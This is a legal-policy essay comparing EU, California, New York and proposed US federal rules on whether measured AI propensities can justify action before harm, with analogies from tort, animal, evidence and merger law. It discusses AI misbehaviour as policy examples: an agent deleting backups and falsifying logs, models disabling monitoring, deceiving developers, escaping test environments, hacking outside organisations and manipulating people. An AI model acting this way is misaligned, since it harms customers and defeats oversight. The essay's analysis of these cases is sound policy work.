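A developer can skip part of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model is usually one that has already passed the full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication also qualifies, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, and the new model must meet three conditions:

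- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- There are no known differences, including differences in propensities, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The developer of an exempt model must still do its own assessment, but it doesn't have to get independent outsiders to test the model before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for the exemption on every identified risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months.

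This exemption makes sense for capabilities. A model that knows less virology than one already on sale probably adds little to the danger of a biological attack, and testing it from scratch would waste scarce experts' time. The exemption suits tendencies less well. A retrained server agent could score slightly below its predecessor on every skill test yet delete backups ten times as often. The condition about propensities applies only if the developer knows about the change, and the exemption removes the outside testers who might have discovered it. A quick benchmark can easily miss such differences, as the scores without pressure in PropensityBench did. Developers could close much of this gap by including propensity tests among the benchmarks, which the word "relevant" arguably requires for loss of control.

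### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

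Article 93 of the Act, the important provision for tendencies, lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk once the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. An evaluation in which a very capable model repeatedly tried to disable its monitoring could well support such a concern. The Commission must substantiate the concern under Article 93, whereas the developer must justify itself under the Code.

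The Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, the Act may miss many tendencies that developers discover in the laboratory, before a model is on sale.

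According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies more questions in November, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which fairly describes the Code's acceptance criteria.

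Article 5 of the Act goes further. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An authority could in principle rely on tests to ban a system before it hurt anyone. A high rate of manipulative replies would not be enough, because the authority would also need evidence that the manipulation changes what people do and that significant harm is likely to follow. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model that manipulated more often did not always persuade more.

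### California: deception outside a test

California's SB 53 was the first American state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Among other duties, it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

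A bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the model must also do this in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

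These conditions are narrow. The model must deceive its developer, so an agent that deletes backups and then tells a customer they are safe doesn't qualify unless it also misleads the developer's monitoring. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as one way such an incident could happen.

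If the server agent, working for a real customer, deleted some backups and then edited its logs to hide this from the developer, that would clearly be deception. The developer could argue that one firm's lost files are nowhere near a catastrophe. The state could reply that a model that falsifies its logs over something small may also do so over something large. The wording seems to allow both readings.

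SB 53 bases reporting on individual incidents rather than on how often a model deceives. A single deception of this kind in real use is reportable, but a model that deceives its developer in 400 of 1,000 tests designed to elicit deception produces no reportable incident.

The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the specific behaviour that occurred. If engineers are testing a model's hacking skills and it unexpectedly tampers with their monitoring, they designed the test to elicit something else, so on a natural reading they would have to report it. The same goes for deception during the developer's own everyday use of the model, and an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers broad automated audits, in which one AI system tries thousands of ways to make another misbehave. A developer could argue that such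 an audit is designed to elicit practically every behaviour.

There are sensible reasons for the exclusion. Without it, a company that ran 10,000 deception tests would have far more to report than one that ran none, and the easiest way to avoid trouble would be to stop testing. Staged deceptions may not show much about how a system behaves in real use, and an emergency office that received thousands of reports of them might overlook a real one.

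The main objection to the exclusion is that it leaves out most of the evidence available before release. By the time a model deceives its developer unprompted, millions of people may already be using it. The developer also designs the evaluation and records its purpose, so it has some control over what counts as an incident. And the worry about discouraging tests is weaker when a bad result leads only to a short report than if it led to a ban.

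This exclusion matters less because the results reach the state in other ways to some extent. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a public report before they release a model, as JD Supra describes. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But developers write these summaries themselves, and could describe a high rate of deception without giving the number. The exclusion seems reasonable for urgent reports of single events, but it means California doesn't require developers to disclose a measured rate itself.

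Under California's SB 53, the developer initially decides whether an incident must be reported. It then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and would have to prove the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Nothing in SB 53 stops a release. Brookings describes the strategy as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

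### New York's retreat from a stronger rule

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version (S6953-B) would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also treated a model's "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, with no exception for tests. The server agent's deletions would have fit the quoted description, but they would not have been reportable because they did not show an increased risk of harm on that scale.

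Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final version has no ban on release, and its definition of an incident largely follows SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a test designed to find a harmful tendency does find one, the result has no more legal effect in New York than in California.

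### Federal bills built on reports and audits

All the federal measures are still proposals. The most developed began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that a bipartisan group of House members released in June 2026, as ArcaMax reported. Developers of frontier models would have to report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI, a federal AI standards centre. Large developers would also have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

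In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one part of this draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) intervenes earlier than California's law in one respect, because it would make a theft of model weights or a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. The bill also covers a model that deceives its developer, but it copies California's exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit such behavior", so a measured tendency alone would never trigger an incident report.

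It could matter more in the audits, which apply to the very largest developers. Auditors assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). To judge that, an auditor would almost certainly have to ask how often the model gets around its safeguards. But because the test also weighs benefits, a very useful model might pass even if a less useful one with the same worrying tendency would fail.

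In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, was seeking a September committee session and new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. BillTrack50 notes that the bill, if passed, would displace state laws that impose their own substantive duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Those could include much of what California and New York have enacted.

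The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes "scheming behavior" and loss of control. The bill comes closer than any other American bill to having the government measure a system's tendencies. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A bad test result would have no automatic consequence, but the department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licences.

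### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act also contains a much stronger power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Civil penalties for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk.

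Test results that show a tendency could help to prove a risk of that kind, but they would be only part of the proof. With enough users, even a rare behaviour becomes imminent, and the server agent would almost certainly wipe somebody's backups within hours. The scale of the damage would be harder to prove, because the Secretary would need evidence that the model could kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property, and that it had access to the means to do so.

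The "kill switch" bill is more clearly a response to events. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch. CISA, a federal cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. CISA could conceivably write a rule that counts certain test results as an emergency, but the examples used to support the bill all involve systems that are already out of control.

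Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would make it harder for the government to block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The draft resembles American merger control in requiring the government to prove its case in court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

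The American government has already restricted access to a model because of a test, without any of these bills. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The researchers had found that the product as a whole would do something dangerous when asked in a particular way. An official acted on that finding within weeks, under a law written for other purposes and with no published threshold for how often the behavior had to occur.

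### Proposals that might let test results suffice

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models "judged unsafe". Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had published no text, and the extent of the power was still under discussion.

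If "unsafe" has no further definition, a measured tendency could justify government action more easily under this proposal than under the others. The government would also act without going to court first, and the company would have to sue to challenge the decision, as in European merger control. Much would then depend on who runs the safety tests, which the negotiators were still arguing about.

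*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), sets out a plan that combines several triggers. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Capability alone would trigger that wait. The power to block training could rest on a tendency, because evaluators who saw a model sabotage its monitoring during development would have a strong case that continuing was risky. The plan is an outline and does not specify the standard of proof.

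### The rules and proposals compared

The table starts with the laws and bills under which a measured tendency would count least and ends with those under which it might be enough to stop a model.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Who bears the burden | What follows | Could a measured tendency alone suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm, or deception of the developer outside a test for it | What the model did | Developer, then attorney general | State, to prove a breach | Report in 15 days; penalty for breach | No |
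| New York RAISE Act (final) | Largely as in California | What the model did | Developer, then state | State, to prove a breach | Report in 72 hours; penalty for breach | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Critical safety incident; developer's size for audits | Incident facts; audits | Developer, CAISI, auditors | Developer, to satisfy auditors | Reports and audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act: reports and audits | Critical safety incident; developer's size for audits | Incident facts; audits | Developer, Under Secretary, auditors | Developer, to satisfy auditors | Reports and audits | No for reports; part of an audit |
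| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Being an advanced AI system | Government tests | Department of Energy | Developer, to take part | No release without taking part | No; results carry no automatic penalty |
| "Kill switch" bill | Emergency, such as loss of control | Left to CISA's rules | Homeland Security | Not settled | Shutdown or limits | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Whatever persuades a court | Court | Government | Block | Only as part of the proof |
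| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Open, could include tests | Secretary of Commerce | Government, to find the risk | Suspension or limits | Only as part of the proof |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Tests, evidence of effects | AI Office or national authority | Authority | Ban and fines | Only with proof of effect and likely harm |
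| EU AI Act and Code, systemic risk | Unacceptable systemic risk | Tests of capability and propensity | Developer, then Commission | Developer, to justify release; Commission, to substantiate concern | Safeguards, delay or recall; fines for breach | Yes, if the model is capable enough and the developer's criteria include it |
| Amodei's plan | Risky training; a much stronger model | Risk assessments, outside tests | Government | Not settled | Block on training; wait of 60 to 90 days | Possibly, for the block |
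| Senate draft | Model "judged unsafe" | Not settled | Government, then federal court | Company would have to sue | Block on release | Possibly |

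## The case for and against acting on a tendency alone

California and New York have both declined to let a test result stop a model, and the proposals that might go further are still short on detail. A legislature that wanted to delay or block a system because of a measured tendency would have to believe four things:

1. Some harms are so large, or so hard to undo, that making the developer pay afterwards neither prevents nor repairs them.
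2. The tendency behind the harm exists before the harm does.
3. Someone can learn about the tendency reliably enough to act on it.
4. Acting early costs less than waiting.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and it may work for one system but not for another. If the hypothetical server agent deletes one customer's backups, the customer can sue and the developer can probably pay. But if the agent runs the servers of several hundred hospitals, and an update makes it delete all their backups on the same night, a lawsuit is a much worse remedy.

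### When paying afterwards is not enough

Economists often compare lawsuits with safety rules using four factors from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984): whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their systems than officials do, which seems to favour liability. The server agent's developer has the weights, the training records and the logs of all 1,000 test runs, while an official has only what the developer hands over. A firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use what it knows, and no official has to guess the right precaution. But liability also gives the firm a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*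 (2026), points out that a record of testing can help the people who sue. If the record showed that engineers saw two deletions and released the agent anyway, it would be evidence that the developer knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) as well as compensation. A developer that never ran the tests would have no such record. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

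The strongest reason for acting early is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety programmes. Even under *strict liability*, where the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, it can't lose more than its $5 billion. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

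| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm to everyone | Price plus expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer does better with the basic one because most of the extra safety protects people whom it could never compensate. Ramakrishnan prefers *negligence*, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful developer then has some chance of paying nothing, so the better programmes are worth more to it. But legal costs and mistakes by courts weaken this incentive. Ramakrishnan also warns of a "gamble for resurrection", in which a developer that already faces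 a ruinous judgment takes even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Whether the developer would be sued depends on the harm. PocketOS knew which agent had deleted its database, but someone manipulated by a chatbot into a bad investment may never realise it. A thousand people with small losses may each decide that a lawyer isn't worth the money. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that AI harms are difficult for courts to handle because they tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and because some are only risks of future harm.

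Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check safe developers as well as dangerous ones. Shavell (2012) argues that this makes a negligence rule inherently cheaper to enforce, so courts can examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do. The advantage is probably small for the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies build them. It would be much larger if the law covered every firm that sells an agent based on someone else's model.

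Overall, Shavell thought that liability suits the typical accident, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. An AI developer can create both kinds of risk with a single model. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both tools is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers can escape paying.

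### The reply from defenders of liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, but thinks courts can solve this by charging developers for catastrophes that almost happened (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or pressures 100 people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, and the drug does each participant $100,000 of harm. Suppose the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

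This proposal has an advantage over acting on a tendency alone because the jury estimates the risk after the system has failed, and the way it failed is new evidence. A regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier and with less information. Weil adds that regulators are good at enforcing known safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones, while a developer that expects to pay for every harm will keep looking.

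The practical difficulties are serious. The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. A legislature could drop the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit. The award needed to deter developers also depends on how often near misses reach court. If only one such release in ten led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same deterrent effect, and many developers could not pay that either.

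The proposal depends above all on near misses, and Weil concedes that it works badly if a catastrophe is likely to happen without smaller accidents first. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, but a model that behaved well until it had the chance to do something very damaging would produce that pattern.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a firm without enough assets to pay has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, but that a compulsory policy makes it pay for expected losses in advance through premiums. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a precedent for AI losses that are catastrophic but still insurable. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this coverage nor raise enough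 capital to self-insure could not release the model.

Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation, which nearly concedes the main point. An underwriter who reads the log of two deletions and refuses to insure the server agent has kept it off the market because of a prediction, before anyone has lost a file. The insurer has better incentives than an official in one respect, since it loses money if it insures a dangerous agent and loses a customer if it turns away a safe one, but it still has to know what the agent tends to do.

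Ramakrishnan has moved away from Weil's position. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. The 2026 article says that these capabilities are now emerging and that ex ante regulation is urgent.

### Whether there is a tendency to find

Some harms may not come from a tendency that anyone could have found in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI systems change with their data and behave differently across settings, so even sophisticated risk assessments can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use. It concludes that the law should pay more attention to what happens after harm.

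Suppose the server agent deletes a backup only if it finds a second copy at the hosting company, and the hosting company's own agent deletes a copy only if the customer still has one. Each agent is harmless when its developer tests it alone, but if they run at the same moment, they can destroy both copies. If propensity is defined as a rate in a given situation, the dangerous tendency was there all along, but nobody had thought to test what happens when another agent is applying the same rule. The objection is therefore mostly about incomplete tests. It is a good reason to keep liability for the harms that testers miss, but a weaker reason to ignore the harms they find. If the agent deletes backups in ordinary disk-cleaning tasks, and the developer sells the same version with the same instructions and tools, the tendency exists before any customer installs it.

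A rule that applies at release would come too late for agents like those that hacked outside organisations before they were on sale. The law would have to apply during development or internal use.

How much evidence a regulator needs about a harmful tendency depends on what it plans to do. Ramakrishnan suggests that getting better evidence may be the most urgent task in governing advanced AI, and requiring tests makes sense because nobody yet knows whether a model has the tendency. A ban needs far better evidence, including evidence that the test results hold in real use. A regulator who can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one should therefore be slow to ban either. Weil is right that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, but that doesn't make a poor estimate more reliable.

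### What early action can cost

Precaution also has risks. Suppose the server agent's previous version deletes backups in 6 of every 1,000 routine tasks and the new one does so in 2. If a regulator blocks the new version for 90 days because its rate is too high, customers keep using the old one. At 10,000 tasks a day, the delay leads to 40 more deletions a day, or 3,600 in total. The regulator has to compare the new agent with whatever people will use instead, which might be a human administrator who makes mistakes when tired.

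Nuclear power shows that this can happen on a large scale. Weil writes that American safety regulation has almost entirely stifled nuclear development, although nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants. If so, some precautions against reactor accidents exposed people to more air pollution. But nuclear plants may be safe partly because regulation was strict, and it's hard to separate the effect of regulation from the safety of the technology itself.

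Fear of a new technology can also be misplaced. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recall that commentators in 2010 worried that synthetic biology would soon let amateurs engineer deadly viruses at home. The amateurs were mostly still learning the basics, and the feared disasters did not follow. Guha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the claim that chatbots would help novices start a pandemic, since they found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. This was a reasonable criticism of the evidence about chatbots in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether today's much stronger models could help novices do so. The synthetic biology case is also only weak evidence that later fears are misplaced.

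Their more lasting point is that a rule may target the wrong thing. If a would-be terrorist still needs a laboratory and raw materials, it may be better to control those than to restrict language models. Similarly, a hosting company that asks for confirmation before deleting a database protects its customers from every careless AI agent or employee. A regulator who has measured a tendency in a model will naturally want to restrict the model, even when requiring confirmation elsewhere would be cheaper.

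Regulation can also protect large companies from competition, which Guha and colleagues count among the dangers of licensing. A large developer can afford 300,000 test runs much more easily than a start-up can. A rule that punishes bad test results would discourage testing, as liability does, unless the tests are compulsory and someone other than the developer has a say in them.

The usual answer is that a catastrophe, unlike a delay, can't be reversed. This is a good argument for a short delay when the possible harm is enormous. It is much less convincing for the server agent, whose damage is often repairable, or for a model that could be helping hospitals or defending computer networks instead of waiting for approval. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about powerful hacking tools, which may help defenders more than attackers once many developers have them.

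Kaminski criticises this kind of regulation from the other direction, arguing that regulating risk assumes society should use the technology and only needs to fix it, which leaves little room to ask whether it should be used at all. Someone who thinks an AI system should never decide who gets parole would still object to a system that rarely made bad decisions.

### Dogs, defendants and character evidence

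The law already uses tendencies in several ways, most literally in cases about animals. New York's courts define a vicious propensity as a tendency to do anything that might endanger people or property "in a given situation", which is close to the definition of an AI propensity. In *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), a dog-bite case, the New York Court of Appeals held that victims can either hold the owner strictly liable, if the owner knew or should have known of the animal's vicious propensities, or try to prove ordinary negligence (New York Appellate Digest, 2025). Sworn statements from postal workers were enough to send the question of what the owners should have known to trial, according to Pospis Law's *NY Court of Appeals Permits Negligence Claims Arising From Animal-Related Injuries*.

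In California, someone who keeps an animal with unusually dangerous tendencies can be responsible for the harm it does "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain" it (Judicial Council of California, *Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Domestic Animal With Dangerous Propensities*, 2025). Evidence of such tendencies usually has to concern the particular animal. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a case about a ram, a Washington appeals court declined to make the owner strictly liable just because rams in general can be dangerous (Siddoway, 2015). For AI, the equivalent would be to test the version on sale rather than infer its behaviour from language models as a group.

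These animal cases give only limited support for acting on a tendency alone. The tendency makes the owner's liability stricter, but the owner pays only after the animal has hurt someone. New York's dangerous-dog statute is a better precedent because it lets a judge act if a dog's behaviour would make a reasonable person fear an imminent serious attack, even if the dog hasn't bitten anyone. The person complaining must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The judge can then order a muzzle or secure confinement, but can order the dog killed only if it has already attacked.

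Criminal law punishes attempts even though the intended harm did not occur. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, a person must intend the crime and take a "substantial step" towards it. Someone who waits outside a bank with a mask and a gun may well have committed an offence, but merely seeming likely to rob a bank is not a crime.

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court went further and upheld a law that lets judges detain defendants before trial because they are dangerous. The government had accused Anthony Salerno of running a Mafia family and taking part in murder conspiracies. The Court held, by six votes to three, that such detention was regulation, not punishment. It stressed that the law applies only to defendants already under arrest for a serious crime, that the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions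 of release would keep others safe, and that the defendant has a lawyer, a hearing and a right of appeal.

Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence weighs against acting on a tendency alone. A prosecutor generally can't use a person's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. If a man is on trial for one burglary, the jury usually won't hear about earlier burglaries offered only to show that he is a burglar. Character can be relevant, but courts worry that jurors will give it too much weight or convict a man for what he has done before. Judges may admit the same burglaries for another purpose, such as showing that he knew how to disable a particular alarm. Rule 406 also allows evidence of a habit, meaning a regular response to a specific situation. A rate measured in defined situations is more like a habit than "bad character", although 2 deletions in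 1,000 runs are too few to be a regular response.

Rule 404 concerns proof of a past act, so it wouldn't stop a regulator from using test results to forecast an agent's behaviour. It would be a useful warning if a customer's backups disappeared and nobody knew whether the agent or an employee had deleted them. The two test deletions would show that the agent could have done it unprompted, but they would be poor evidence that it did, and a jury might easily give them too much weight.

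When the law allows a tendency to count against someone before any harm occurs, it usually requires a specific past event, such as a dog's threatening behaviour or an arrest for a serious crime. It also limits the response and demands fairly strong proof. A recorded deletion in a test is more specific than a general impression that an agent is careless, and it arguably resembles a dog's lunge at a fence. But the engineers arranged the situation, which criminal courts are wary of. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for ordering illegal pornography because the government had spent 26 months encouraging him and had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the encouragement began.

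PropensityBench, which sends models up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, somewhat resembles that operation. The comparison is limited because the entrapment rule protects people from a government that tempts them into crime, and a test doesn't wrong a model in that way. Pressure in a test is fair if customers put the agent under similar pressure.

### Fairness to people and to companies

Many people object to penalizing anyone for something that hasn't happened. The objection is powerful for human beings, because a person who seems likely to commit a crime can still decide not to, and detention takes that decision away. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in his *Salerno* dissent that the detention law undermined the presumption of innocence.

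An AI agent has no such right under current law, and an order to fix it is not a judgment of its developer's character. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and few people regard a refusal as punishment. The developer can also fix the problem by retraining the agent or adding a lock, while a defendant has far fewer ways to persuade a court that they have become less dangerous.

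Companies already have duties that depend on other people's tendencies. Ramakrishnan cites a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, because the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI developer is more closely connected to its agent's conduct than an employer is to an employee's, because the developer made the agent.

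This answers most of the fairness objection when the order is to fix the agent and test it again, but it is a weaker answer when the order destroys the company. Suppose the server agent is the only product of a start-up with 30 employees and enough money for two months. A 90-day delay that would barely affect Google could close the firm, and its employees would lose their jobs whether the state called the delay regulation or punishment. If the two deletions later turned out to come from mislabelled backups, it would be too late to save the firm.

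A start-up whose agent is blocked might never be able to prove the regulator wrong, because an agent kept off the market builds up no record of safe use. Similarly, a detained defendant can't show that they would have behaved well if released. If a regulator approves an agent that then wipes a hospital's records, the public will probably hear about it, but if it blocks a harmless agent, usually only the developer complains. Officials who want to avoid public blame will therefore tend to block too many harmless agents.

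The state can avoid some of this unfairness by publishing its threshold in advance and offering a quick retest. It can also require a lock on deletion instead of banning the agent, and fine only developers that hide results or ignore orders. A start-up that obeys every rule may still run out of money while it waits. If the delay is for the public's benefit, there is a decent case for the public to pay part of the cost, especially when the evidence against the agent was weak.

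## How merger law turned a predicted effect into a legal test

A company whose merger the state blocks is in much the same position as the start-up with the blocked agent. It hasn't overcharged anyone, and it can never show that its prices would have stayed low. American courts have nevertheless been blocking mergers based on predictions for more than 60 years. The statute doesn't define how much harm is too much or how likely it must be, so judges had to work out both.

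### Why Congress wrote "may be"

Section 7 of the Clayton Act (*Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, 2024) forbids an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or if it may tend towards a monopoly. The worry is that a firm with fewer rivals can charge more or offer less. The government doesn't have to show that a customer has already paid a higher price or that the companies meant harm.

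Congress passed the original version in 1914, but it covered only purchases of shares, so a company could avoid it by buying its rival's factories instead. Congress closed this gap in 1950. In *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), a case about one shoe company's purchase of another, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the amendment's history in detail. Members of Congress had been alarmed by figures on the merger wave of 1940 to 1947, in which companies holding $5.2 billion in assets, about 5.5 percent of all manufacturing assets, had disappeared. Some supporters admitted that most of the damage had already been done, but they wanted to protect the companies that were still independent.

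The Sherman Act of 1890 let the government attack monopolies and cartels that had already formed, but Congress wanted a law that worked earlier. At the hearings, people disagreed about whether "may be" meant that harm had to be possible, probable or certain, and each reading had some support in older cases. The Senate committee settled on "reasonable probability" because a mere possibility was not enough, and requiring certainty would defeat the purpose of stopping restraints on trade before they fully developed. The Court said that Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties".

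The language of later decisions sounds even closer to that of the AI debate. According to a passage quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falstaff Brewing Corp*, the government need not prove actual restraints, and a "tendency" toward monopoly or a "reasonable likelihood" of substantially less competition is enough. *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*, a 2025 law review article, examines how courts could apply the statute's words about tending to create a monopoly.

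These cases support the view that a legislature can make a probable effect illegal and that courts can apply the rule before the effect begins. Their use of the word "tendency" doesn't make the analogy with AI much closer, because in merger cases it usually means a market's drift towards fewer firms, whereas an AI system's tendency is specific to that system and a particular kind of situation.

Congress also left "substantially" undefined, and the Court thought Congress had deliberately avoided purely mathematical tests. Judges were supposed to look at the whole industry, including whether a few firms already dominated it, whether it was moving in that direction and how easily new firms could enter. They also had to consider that some mergers help competition, such as when two small companies combine to compete with a much larger one. This guidance is sensible for a judge with plenty of time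 but much less helpful to two companies deciding whether to sign a merger agreement.

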